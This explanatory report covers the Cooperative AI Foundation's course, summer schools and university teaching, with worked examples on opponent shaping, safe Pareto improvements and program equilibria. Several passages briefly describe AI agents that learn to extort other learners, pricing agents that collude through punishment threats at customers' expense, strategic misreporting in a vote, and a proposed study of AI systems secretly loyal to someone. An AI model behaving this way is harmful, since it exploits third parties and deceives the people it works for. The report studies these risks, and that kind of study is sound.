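CAIF teaches repeated play through Nicky Case's *Evolution of Trust*, an interactive game in which various strategies meet and the successful ones spread. One of them is Copycat, better known as tit for tat, which holds back at first and then repeats the other player's last move. Unlike grim trigger, Copycat forgives, so a player can grab, hold back for one round while Copycat retaliates, and grab again, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is worth 5/(1 − γ²), compared with 3/(1 − γ) for always holding back, so exploiting Copycat is more profitable unless γ, the probability of another round, is at least ⅔. Players must therefore expect at least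 three rounds on average, compared with two under grim trigger.

Forgiveness is useful when players make mistakes. If one of two grim players grabs by accident, both soon get 1 per round and never recover. After the same accident, two Copycats take turns grabbing and average 2.5 each, not much below the 3 they had before. Neither rule is best in all conditions, and in CAIF's exercise after the game, learners work out which features of the environment decided the winner. The appendix includes an optional textbook chapter on repeated games for learners who want the formal treatment.

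### Shaping what the other side learns

In the repeated dilemma, each player responds to what the other does. A player can also try to influence what the other learns to do, which researchers call opponent shaping. CAIF introduces this idea with an example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the friend who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both get 0.

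Suppose the Bach lover learns by trial and error. If the Stravinsky lover goes to Stravinsky every time, the Bach lover never gets anything for choosing Bach, so learns to choose Stravinsky and gets 1 while the friend gets 2. In CAIF's definition, the Stravinsky lover has found the best response to the other's learning method rather than to the other's current behaviour. The friends end up together, but whichever one refuses to adapt decides where they go, and if both refuse, neither gets anything.

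The required material explains the idea only in words. The best-known way to put it into practice is LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). Let a be a number that governs how Alice's assistant behaves, and b the same for Bob's. Their average payoffs, V_A and V_B, depend on both numbers. An ordinary learner changes a in whatever direction raises V_A and treats b as fixed. LOLA assumes that Bob's assistant is about to take a learning step of its own, of size η ∂V_B/∂b, and takes account of how a affects that step. The update is

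a ← a + δ [ ∂V_A/∂a + η (∂V_A/∂b)(∂²V_B/∂a∂b) ],

where δ is the size of Alice's own step. The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary one. The second multiplies how much Alice gains when b rises by how much a higher a pushes Bob's learning towards a higher b. Real agents have many such numbers, so the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the logic is the same.

A small example shows what the extra term does. Let a be the chance that Alice's assistant holds back after Bob's has held back, and suppose it always grabs after Bob's has grabbed. Let b be the chance that Bob's assistant holds back in any round. Over many rounds, the payoffs in the table average V_A = 1 + 4b − ab − ab² for Alice's assistant and V_B = 1 + 4ab − b − ab² for Bob's. If a and b both start at ½, the ordinary term is −b − b² = −0.75, so an ordinary learner stops returning favours, since each one lowers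 its own payoff. The extra term is η × 3 × 3 = 9η. If η is 0.1, the total is +0.15, and Alice's assistant learns to return favours more often. This makes holding back more rewarding for Bob's assistant.

Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners mostly arrived at something like tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. Later researchers found several problems with the method. One is that LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, which can be too few. In the example, if both assistants already cooperate fully (a and b are 1), the total is −2 + 2η. With η at 0.1, this is −1.8, so Alice's assistant starts to return fewer favours, because its calculation leaves out how far Bob's behaviour would decline over many steps.

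LOLA also assumes that the other side is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the other side uses LOLA too. Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2019) that this can leave both worse off. One of their games can serve as a version of Alice and Bob's online service. Alice's assistant uses an amount x and Bob's an amount y. Alice gets 2x − (x + y)² and Bob gets 2y − (x + y)², where the square is the cost of congestion. Two ordinary learners settle at a total use of 1, which gives each 0 if they share it equally. Two LOLA learners each predict that using more will lead the other to use less. With η at 0.1, they settle at a total of 1.25, and with equal shares each gets about −0.31. LOLA therefore increased their use, although both would have gained from reducing it. At an equally shared total of ½, each would have got 0.25.

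Timon Willi and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by having each agent model the other as a LOLA learner, then as a learner that expects LOLA, and so on. They found that this gives consistent beliefs if the process converges, which it doesn't always do. CAIF's course includes a required 30-minute exercise on the same problem, in which students consider two agents that try to shape each other.

LOLA also requires information about the other side's payoffs and how it learns, which a rival company is unlikely to share. Chris Lu and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement by having an agent learn from experience how its opponents change over many rounds of training. Their agents reached good joint results when they played one another, but learned to extort ordinary learners.

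### Rules, norms and human groups

An agent that shapes others can influence them only through its own moves. Unit 5 of CAIF's course, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, covers people or systems that can change the rules. Economists call the search for good rules mechanism design. An optional exercise on voting shows why it is hard. Three voters rank candidates A, B and C. A candidate gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, and ties are broken alphabetically. Two voters rank B first, A second and C last, while the third prefers A, then B, then C. If everyone votes honestly, B beats A by 5 points to 4. But if the third voter falsely ranks B last, A and B tie at 4, and A wins. An AI agent that negotiates for its user would find such tricks quickly.

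Rules also need a designer with the power to impose them and a reason to want cooperation. Owners of social media platforms have that power, and CAIF asks learners whether they use it to promote cooperation. When nobody is in charge, norms can take the place of rules. If a group punishes anyone who grabs, and the punishment lowers the offender's payoff by more than 2, Alice and Bob's assistants will hold back as they would under a binding contract. The group has to know who did what, so the unit ends with proposals to give AI agents verifiable identities. One required paper describes agents built on Claude that learned to use information about others' past behaviour and began to reward those who had treated third parties well.

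Unit 6, *AI for Human Cooperation*, covers the field's more hopeful side. Learners read about the AI Economist, a simulation in which one AI system learns to set taxes while simulated taxpayers learn how to respond. They also study Pol.is, which Taiwan has used to collect public opinion on proposed laws, and have to explain why its users can't reply to one another directly. An optional talk introduces Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. CAIF points out that even a technically good tool needs people to accept it as legitimate. This unit has less game theory than any other after the first and is probably the easiest for someone from politics or journalism.

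### When better cooperation makes things worse

Unit 7 covers the risks of the skills in the earlier units. In *Back-fire Risks*, CAIF calls essentially every ability to influence others dual-use, meaning that it can serve good and harmful ends. Besides deception and threats, which its website already warned of, CAIF points out that the chance to commit first can start a race. If Alice's and Bob's assistants both hurry to commit to grabbing unless the other side pays, neither pays and both get 1.

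The same threat of punishment can sustain either cooperation or collusion. If the two assistants in the payoff table set prices for competing shops, holding back means keeping the price high, and grabbing means undercutting the other shop. The payoffs are the same, so grim trigger still works if γ is at least ½, and the threat of an endless price war keeps both prices high. The shops get 3 each instead of 1, at their customers' expense. The agents need the same memory, patience and willingness to punish as when they were sparing a shared service. Only the effect on people outside the game has changed, and the payoff table doesn't show that effect. CAIF tells learners that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. It had already written in its 2024 strategy that it wanted to "control" cooperation between AI systems rather than "encourage" it.

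CAIF's main answer is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It admits that nobody yet has a clear answer about what this means for cooperative AI. It advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose a project or publish, to be cautious, and to consult colleagues who care about safety. This advice is sensible but gives newcomers little guidance, because it doesn't name any kind of work to avoid. The unit's longest exercise is more demanding and has learners spend 45 minutes going back through the papers from earlier units to look for results that could do harm.

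Clifton's research agenda, which BlueDot dropped from its alignment course, is required reading in this unit. Learners spend 15 minutes on it, 10 minutes less than Ngo once asked for, but the reading now includes a section on the possible downsides of research on cooperation.

The unit on differential progress may come too late. The subject was third of five main units in the older version and is now seventh of eight. If people drop out of CAIF's course as they did from BlueDot's, some will learn how to shape an opponent in week 4 and leave before the week on why that could be dangerous. CAIF mentions the danger in unit 4, but only in one sentence that is easy to miss.

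### Who takes the course

CAIF says it expects little prior knowledge, as long as applicants can comfortably read academic papers. Past participants include a doctoral student in economics, a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a lecturer in computer science. According to CAIF's *How to Engage with the Curriculum*, most of the required material has no prerequisites, but most of the optional material does. A journalist could therefore finish the course without the mathematics and get the same certificate as an engineer who learned a good deal of it.

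At least one participant already knew some of the material. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI Through an LLM Lens*, Hewson describes rereading Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper for the first week, having already based two blog posts on it. On the second reading, he realised that he had been forcing its ideas to fit today's language models, and he gave up a third post that did the same. That kind of realisation is useful for someone who wants to do research, but one blog post is little evidence of what a complete newcomer would gain.

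Unit 8, *Prioritisation*, prepares learners for what comes after the course. They watch a talk by Lewis Hammond on choosing research problems and spend an hour drafting their own agenda. They spend another hour on CAIF's 2025 call for grant applications, deciding which further area should be a high priority. CAIF then lists its summer school, fellowships and grants. This is a good route from introductory study to supervised research and funding, and few reading courses offer one. But newcomers also learn what matters in the field largely from its main funder, although CAIF encourages them to disagree with its priorities.

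NataliaFA, who works at CAIF, announced a summer school for 3 to 7 August 2026, in the middle of the eight-week course. Anyone who wanted to finish the curriculum before the school had to study it alone or have taken the course in an earlier run.

CAIF's course page has no figures for enrolment, completion or later careers, so it is unclear how many people the course brings into cooperative AI. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, gives numbers for the summer school, the doctoral fellowship and a contest, but mentions the curriculum only as something CAIF had developed. CAIF takes applications, asks for feedback after every unit and issues certificates, so it could probably publish at least the enrolment and completion figures with little extra work.

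## The Cooperative AI Summer School, 2023 to 2026

CAIF held its first summer school in London in July 2023, before it had an online course or any other curriculum for newcomers, and has held one every summer since. At each school, a few dozen people spend four or five days on lectures, discussion and their own work.

| | London, 2023 | Santa Cruz, 2024 | Marlow, 2025 | Toronto, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
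| Dates | 16–19 July | 19–23 June | 9–13 July | 3–7 August |
| Participants | About 50 | 46 | Over 65 | 45 |
| Fee for students | £249 | $350 | £250 | £275 |
| Fee for professionals | £499 | $700 | £500 | £550 |
| Some of the speakers | Noam Brown, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster, Joel Leibo | Noam Brown, Fei Fang, Gillian Hadfield, Joseph Halpern | Vincent Conitzer, Kate Larson, Audrey Tang, Michael Wellman | Zhijing Jin, Noam Kolt, Marc Lanctot, Caspar Oesterheld |

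The London figure comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). In four years the school has had places for slightly more than 200 people, while BlueDot has trained about 12,000. CAIF doesn't say how many people apply, but it reports on its *Summer School 2025* page that applications had far outnumbered places for the past two years. The number of places therefore probably limits the school's reach more than lack of interest does.

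Many of the speakers wrote the work that newcomers to the field now read. The London speakers included Foerster, who developed LOLA; Edward Hughes, a co-author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*; and Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda BlueDot began dropping from its alignment course that year.

The fee covers a hotel room and most meals, and CAIF waives it for people whose university or employer can't pay. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), CAIF spent £249,931 on events in 2024, not counting staff, and received £7,038 in event funding. The main events were the school and a retreat for 38 senior researchers. If they account for nearly all the spending, CAIF spent about £3,000 per person. The income equals roughly 25 student fees, so about half of the school's 46 participants, and perhaps more,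 probably paid nothing.

### From newcomers to people already in the field

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wanted its summer school to bring more researchers into cooperative AI and teach them the fundamentals. Applicants needed basic knowledge of AI and its mathematics. If too many applied, CAIF planned to favour people with the strongest evidence of interest, people already in graduate study or relevant work, and people from under-represented backgrounds.

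The Cooperative AI Foundation's application form, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, asked for a CV and two answers of up to 200 words, one on why the applicant wanted to learn more about cooperative AI and the other on the field's most important challenges. The foundation judged applicants on five criteria: potential for impact, motivation, career stage, their view of the field's priorities, and what they would add to the group. Most attendees had just started a PhD or hoped to start one soon.

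For 2025, CAIF kept these criteria and still promised "a firm grounding" in the field. It also invited people from sociology and economics and asked for a track record of impressive work, taking career stage into account.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026* instead describes an "advanced programme" for people already working in or studying cooperative AI. Applicants had to submit something they had written in the last two years, as main author or a significant co-author, on cooperative AI or a closely related subject. A good blog post counted as much as a published paper. CAIF read the submissions and invited some of the writers to apply in full. It advised people with nothing to submit to take the online course, and said that those who completed it with strong engagement might be directly invited to apply.

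The change was less abrupt than the descriptions suggest, because CAIF had already told applicants in *Summer School 2024* that successful candidates would be working in or close to the field. But in 2024 a machine-learning student who had only recently heard of cooperative AI could get in with a good CV and 400 thoughtful words. In 2026 the same student would have had to find the course, work through it and probably write something worth reading by the 22 March deadline.

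This is a sensible way to use 45 places, since people who already know the basics can get more out of a week with experienced researchers. It also makes the school less useful for teaching what alignment courses leave out, because newcomers now have to find the subject and learn its basics before applying. Alignment students who do discover the subject have one possible route in, because CAIF accepts posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, as written work.

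CAIF posts recordings of the lectures on YouTube, so newcomers can learn from them without attending, but they miss the projects, the feedback and the chance to meet a future supervisor.

### Lectures, posters and projects

Lectures were the core of the week in Marlow, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025). Some were about theory, including Conitzer's on how AI agents might cooperate on grounds that people can't use and Larson's on coalitions, in which self-interested agents work together and share what they gain.

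Coalitions can be unstable. Suppose three agents can earn 100 together, any two can earn 90 without the third, and one alone earns nothing. An equal split gives each about 33, but any two could leave and take 45 each. No other split works either, because each of the three pairs must receive at least 90 to stay. Those amounts add up to 270 and count every agent twice, so the three agents would need 135, but they have only 100. Larson discussed this kind of stability, and also whether each agent's share reflects what it contributes.

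Wellman's lecture was about testing agents that learn. They are hard to evaluate because each agent's environment includes all the others, which keep adapting. A meta-game analysis makes this more manageable by treating whole strategies, rather than single moves, as the options in a payoff table. In Toronto, Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind presented Policy-Space Response Oracles, a method that builds on the same idea. Researchers start with a few strategies and find a stable mix of them. They then train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mix, add it to the table and repeat.

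Other lectures needed less mathematics. In Marlow, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described how citizens deliberating online came up with a way to fight fake adverts without censorship, by slowing connections to the servers that hosted them. In Toronto, the legal scholar Noam Kolt asked how AI systems might be designed to follow the law, and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto discussed why agents built on language models sometimes fail to cooperate.

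Participants in Marlow could question the speakers in small groups during office hours and arrange one-on-one meetings. They presented their own research in poster sessions and short talks. They also used Pol.is, an opinion-gathering tool, to propose statements about cooperative AI and vote on them. Most agreed that AI systems should be cautiously cooperative rather than too trusting, but participants disagreed about whether these systems will need explicit rules for when to cooperate.

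Both schools included team projects, but in Toronto these took up the whole second half of the week, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026). Teams could propose theory, experiments, policy work or a research tool. One proposal was about how AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone might behave among other agents. Another was about how well language models can work out a person's preferences when they vote on that person's behalf.

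The teams began with a workshop on theories of change, led by Cecilia Tilli. A theory of change sets out the steps by which a project is supposed to lead to a result. In a bargaining project, for example, the team might find a better procedure, companies might build it into their agents, and fewer negotiations might then break down. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see which is weakest. Here it is probably the second, since companies need a reason to adopt the procedure.

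Lewis Hammond then taught a session on research methods, and the teams put their proposals through red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses. This part of the programme would be the hardest to copy in a reading course. Learners in CAIF's online course also draft a research agenda, but they do it in an hour and without a team.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld's lecture in Toronto was about how hard it is to predict which equilibrium agents will reach, since many situations have several. The same problem came up when Alice and Bob's assistants met repeatedly. One of the remedies he presented is to change the situation so that everyone does at least as well as they would have otherwise, whichever equilibrium the agents reach.

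*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed this idea for people who act through representatives. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody ends up worse off no matter how the representatives would have played the original game.

Their main example is the demand game, retold here with a different story and numbers. Alice's and Bob's assistants want the same ten hours of computing time, and each can either insist on six hours or give way. Each can also bring a program that crashes the other side's jobs. If both bring it and both insist, neither gets anything. If neither brings it and both insist, they waste four hours arguing and split the remaining six. If only one brings it, that side takes nine hours and the other loses an hour of earlier work.

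| What the assistants do | Both have the program | Neither has it | Neither has it, as the assistants are told to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Alice's insists | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Only Bob's insists | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both give way | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

A faithful assistant will bring the program. If the other side comes without it, the program is worth nine hours, compared with six at most. If the other side has it, an assistant that brings its own and insists gets at least 0 instead of −1.

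Alice and Bob could agree to ban the programs, but this might leave them worse off. Suppose each assistant insists with probability q, set so that the other does equally well by insisting or giving way. With the programs, insisting brings 6(1 − q) hours on average and giving way brings 5 − q. These are equal when q is 1/5, and each side then averages 4.8 hours. Without the programs, a clash still leaves each side with 3 hours, so insisting brings 6 − 3q on average and q rises to 1/2. Each side's average falls to 4.5 hours because the assistants clash much more often.

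Oesterheld and Conitzer propose changing the assistants' goals as well as their options. Alice and Bob ban the programs and tell both assistants to treat a clash as worth 0 hours, though it is really worth 3. The game looks the same to the assistants as it did with the programs, so each still insists one time in five. They clash one time in 25, and the average rises from 4.8 to 4.92 hours.

The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on the assistants choosing at random. The assistants now reach the same row of the table without the programs as they would have reached with them, and neither user does worse in any row. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on who should give way, or even predict who will.

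The argument assumes that the assistants never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make essentially the same assumptions in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). In their notation, a matching φ between the outcomes of two such games is Pareto improving if u_i(φ(a)) ≥ u_i(a) for every player i and every outcome a, where u_i is player i's payoff.

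Alice must also trust Bob's side of the agreement, because secretly bringing the program would get Bob nine hours. She can easily find out later whether his assistant used it, but checking what value he told the assistant to put on a clash is much harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study improvements based on promises that others can verify afterwards.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes a different approach, called renegotiation. Alice and Bob each submit a program that specifies how to bargain. When both are renegotiation programs, they compute the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both people. Neither Alice nor Bob has to tell their assistant anything false about the value of a conflict.

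The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a danger that the approach could help with. Two AI systems might each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. The first row of the table shows this case, the only one in which Alice and Bob's agreement changes the result.

But making clashes less harmful can encourage people to risk them. With the programs, an assistant that always insists benefits Alice only if Bob's insists less than a fifth of the time. Under the agreement, it benefits her as long as Bob's insists less than half the time. The guarantee holds for the assistants they would have chosen without the agreement, but it may fail if knowing about the agreement leads them to choose tougher ones.

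Nathaniel Sauerberg was also on the team that won the prize for best project in Toronto, with Matīss Apinis, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri. They proposed to study bargaining between two parties who meet only once and don't know everything about each other, and asked whether changing what the parties know could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose Alice's assistant is selling an hour of computing time that is worth nothing to her. It is worth either 10 or 4 to Bob, with equal probability, and only his assistant knows which. Bob's assistant accepts any price up to the true value. If Alice's assistant asks for 10, it sells half the time and earns 5 on average. If it asks for 4, it always sells but earns only 4. It therefore does better to ask for 10, even though half the time this prevents a sale that could have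 benefited both Alice and Bob.

If Bob's assistant has to prove the true value before Alice's assistant names a price, Alice earns 7 on average and Bob still gets nothing. This isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because it can leave Bob worse off. If Alice's assistant would otherwise have been cautious and asked for 4, Bob loses the 6 he would have kept whenever the hour was worth 10 to him.

Disclosing the value later works better. If Bob's assistant refuses a price above 4, a trusted device checks the value and, only if it is 4, completes the sale at 2. A refused offer of 10 then brings each side 2 instead of nothing, and an accepted offer has the same result as before. Bob's assistant can't gain by pretending the value is 4, because the device checks it. But a cautious seller might start asking for 10 once the device can complete a sale after a refusal. The team would then face the same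 problem as in the demand game, where having a fallback changes how people bargain.

### Evidence of the school's effect

CAIF's main evidence is a survey of the 2024 participants, in which 74% said the school had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Tilli cautions that the foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable effect.

She gives the 74% figure without the number of people who answered. If all 46 participants answered, 34 of them reported more motivation. If only 23 answered, 17 positive answers would also make 74%, and the share among all participants could be anywhere from 37 to 87%, depending on what the other 23 thought.

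Even a complete survey would be hard to interpret, because CAIF chose participants partly for their motivation. Some of the remaining 26% may have been the keenest people there, with little room to become more motivated. Other respondents may have answered generously out of gratitude, or because CAIF also awards grants and fellowships in their field. The survey is still reasonable evidence that most respondents left encouraged, but it can't show how long the feeling lasted, what they learned, or whether any of them changed their plans.

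Participants tend to like summer schools. According to The AI Education Foundation's *Trustees' Annual Report & Financial Statements* (2024), 95.5% of respondents over four years recommended the charity's AI summer school. CAIF's question about motivation is more informative than a question about satisfaction, because someone can enjoy a week and still decide the field isn't for them. But neither result shows what participants did afterwards.

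*Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* is a more detailed account by Chacon-Chamorro (2025), a doctoral student who presented a poster there on how groups of agents recover from disruption. On the last day, her team designed a way to measure an agent's truthfulness by the relevant information it leaves out. They found that the reason for an omission matters, because an agent may leave something out strategically, for safety or by accident. She left with new contacts and ideas for her thesis, and has since posted a list of recommended cooperative AI readings on her blog.

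Her account is believable and warm, but she wrote it two days after the school ended. She had already written a paper on her subject, so the school hardly brought her into the field. For someone like her, the main benefit was probably meeting people with similar interests, which can matter a great deal to a student whose department has nobody else working on the subject.

The 2026 prizewinners were even further along in their careers. Sauerberg already held a CAIF doctoral fellowship and had presented his work on safe Pareto improvements in March, in CAIF's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026). Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, who won best poster, had spoken in another CAIF seminar in May. Both may well have successful careers in cooperative AI, but little of that success could be credited to the school.

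The same difficulty would affect a simple count of how many participants later work in the field. Suppose 65% of them do, but 60% would have done so without the school. The count would look impressive, but the school's effect would be only 5 percentage points. As CAIF gets better at choosing people who are already committed, the count will rise even if the school has no effect.

CAIF could get a better estimate by comparing participants with applicants who only just missed a place. It may already have much of the data, because it asked on its 2024 application form to keep applicants' details for up to seven years, for a database of people in the field. One year's applicants would be too few. If 65% of 46 participants and 50% of 46 near misses went on to work in cooperative AI, the gap would be about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 200 people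 in each group, roughly four years of applicants, the same gap would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

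## University groups, game-theory teaching and the PhD fellowship

Several of the summer school's lecturers also teach at universities, where students can spend years on the subject instead of five days. This route is older than CAIF. Columbia University's 2020 course page for *Economics, AI, and Optimization* lists related graduate courses going back to 2013, when Tim Roughgarden taught algorithmic game theory at Stanford. In 2016, Sanmay Das taught multi-agent systems at Washington University, and Vincent Conitzer taught game theory, voting and mechanism design at Duke. Students who wanted to work on cooperation between AI systems could learn most of the tools in such courses before the field had a name.

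They could also present their work at established conferences. The main one for systems of several agents is AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. Foerster and colleagues presented LOLA there in 2018, and Oesterheld and Conitzer presented safe Pareto improvements in 2021. EC, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, covers markets, auctions, voting and other subjects that both computer scientists and economists study. Students who submit a paper to either conference get criticism from specialists outside their own group, which a reading course can't easily provide.

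### What the students read

Kate Larson, who lectured on coalitions at the summer school in Marlow, taught a graduate course on multi-agent systems in early 2025. Its reading list, in the University of Waterloo's *CS886* (2025), starts with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and the *Nature* commentary that followed it. After a week of background on game theory and multi-agent learning, students read two or three research papers a week, 19 in all. They bid for the papers they wanted to present, proposed a project in February and handed in a report on it in April.

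| Topic | Papers | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2 | Reputation and social norms; language-model agents that share a limited resource |
| Learning and social dilemmas | 2 | LOLA; inequity aversion |
| Complex groups | 2 | Inferring how a group works from what its members do; the AI Economist |
| Strategic reasoning | 2 | An AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy; tests of language models' economic rationality |
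| Mechanism design | 2 | Designing rules for agents that adapt to them; mechanism design for language models |
| Social choice and voting | 2 | Statements that represent a population's opinions; the Habermas Machine |
| Alignment | 3 | Training language models on human preferences or written principles |
| Learning from human feedback | 2 | Hidden differences between the people who give feedback; treating the training as a game |
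| Miscellaneous | 2 | Aligning AI with many people whose values differ |

CAIF's online course covers several of these subjects too, but Larson's students work from the research papers, so they see, for example, how Foerster and colleagues derived LOLA's learning rule.

The last seven of the 19 papers on Larson's course (37%) are about alignment, while cooperation between AI systems never made up more than about 4% of the required reading in BlueDot's alignment courses. Larson's students therefore learn much more about alignment than alignment students learn about multi-agent systems. The first share is measured in papers and the second in minutes, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.

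Conitzer has since moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). In spring 2025 the lab offered a course called Foundations of Cooperative AI, which FOCAL describes as a bit broader than its own research. Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda for that research starts with repeated games, which apply to people as much as to machines, and moves on to ideas that seem far-fetched for people but may suit software.

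One of these ideas is a form of disarmament, in which the players take turns giving up some of their options and check each other's progress before they continue. Another is cooperation between copies. Suppose Alice's and Bob's assistants are the same program and have the same information. Both will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. An assistant that reasons this way holds back, as it should under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, it should count only the effects of its own choice. It can't cause the other assistant to hold back, so it grabs.

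Philosophers have argued about this conflict since Robert Nozick described it in 1969. People seldom have to settle it, because they don't meet exact copies of themselves. But copying software is normal, and Alice and Bob may well use the same company's assistant. Yet Conitzer and Oesterheld find little in the philosophical literature on how to build an agent that learns to cooperate with its copies.

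What students learn about cooperation in a course on multi-agent systems still depends a great deal on who teaches it. In MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, Gabriele Farina and Constantinos Daskalakis concentrate on how to compute and learn equilibria, with examples from Go, poker, Diplomacy and Stratego. Tan Zhi Xuan's course in Singapore is about cooperation throughout. According to CoSI Lab (2025), students start with how one agent works out another's goals from its actions, then study norms, institutions and negotiation, and finally what all this implies for alignment.

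### Programs that read each other's code

One result in FOCAL's field illustrates the skills this training develops, because following it takes some game theory, probability and computer science. Two players, Alice and Bob, each submit a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair of programs is a program equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz named this idea in 2004, though others had described it as early as 1984.

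The simplest example is a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and grabs otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit it, they get 3 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program grabs and she gets at most 1. This gives the prisoner's dilemma a cooperative equilibrium, which it doesn't have when people play it once.

This equilibrium is very fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, until recently FOCAL's assistant director, told Daniel Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one program would break it. Two teams that write their code separately are very unlikely to produce the same text, even if both want to cooperate.

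Critch's programs, which cooperate when they can prove that the other side will, don't have this weakness. They have another, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out: it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. But someone who can't analyse a program may still be able to run it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore proposed a program with two instructions:

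1. With a small probability ε, hold back.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one, and copy what it does.

Without the first instruction, two such programs would never finish, because Alice's would run Bob's, which would run Alice's, and so on for ever. With it, every run has a chance of ending the chain. If ε is 0.1, a program needs nine simulations on average, and the chance that it needs 50 or more is 0.9⁵⁰, about one in 200. The last program in the chain holds back, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so both assistants are certain to hold back, however long the chain is.

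Now suppose Bob submits a program that always grabs. With probability ε, Alice's program holds back and Bob gets 5. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, which grabs, so Alice's program grabs too and Bob gets 1. His average is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, or 1.4 when ε is 0.1. This average is less than the 3 he would get by cooperating as long as ε is less than ½.

Bob can do better with a program that grabs only now and then. Let d be the probability that his program grabs each time anyone runs it. Alice's program then holds back with probability 1 − (1 − ε)d. The simulation and the real game use separate random draws, so her program sometimes sees Bob's hold back in the simulation just before it grabs in earnest. Bob's average works out at

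3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is ⅓ or less, neither of the terms with d can be positive, so he can't gain by grabbing, however often he does it. If ε is 0.4, grabbing one time in six gets him about 3.02, slightly more than cooperation, although grabbing every time would get him only 2.6. So the limit for this table is ⅓, not ½. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, and there the same program works for any ε up to ⅔.

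The limit of ⅓ on ε matches a condition in repeated games. Copycat, the rule that repeats the other player's last move, resists exploitation only if the chance of another round is at least ⅔. Here the chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, must also be at least ⅔. Oesterheld designed the program as a version of Copycat for players who meet only once and simulate the earlier rounds.

In the 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that the simulating program also cooperates with the proof-based kind. Suppose Alice submits the simulating program and Bob submits one that holds back if it can prove that Alice's will. Alice's program either holds back at once or copies the choice Bob's makes, so if Bob's holds back, hers does too. Löb's theorem guarantees, as it did for two of Critch's programs, that the proof Bob's program is looking for exists, so his program finds it and both hold back. Two teams could therefore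 cooperate without agreeing on a design in advance, which isn't possible with the program that checks for identical code.

Simulation is harder with three players because each program has two others to simulate. With ε at 0.1, every run starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so they may multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds they simulate. Each simulated program gets a shortened list, so the simulations must end. Without a shared list, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz showed to be possible.

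Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but with so many equilibria, the terms may not be fair. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a program that holds back only 60% of the time if the other side always holds back, and otherwise always grabs. With the payoffs in the table, Alice would average 3.8 by using this program, and Bob would average 1.8. Bob would still accept, since refusing gets him 1.

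### The groups behind the research

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first major grant to FOCAL, and lists it as $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, covering research, workshops, online seminars and visits by outside researchers. According to CAIF's *Announcements*, another $3 million was to come from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, which had also provided CAIF's founding money. CAIF's share was therefore one seventh of the announced total. The lab depended on funders interested in cooperative AI, but probably not on CAIF's grant in particular.

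CAIF's contribution is clearer at the University of Oxford, where it funded the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) as Jakob Foerster was setting it up. The grant of £166,370 for 2021 to 2023 allowed the lab to hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. FLAIR works on agents that take account of how others learn, the problem LOLA addressed.

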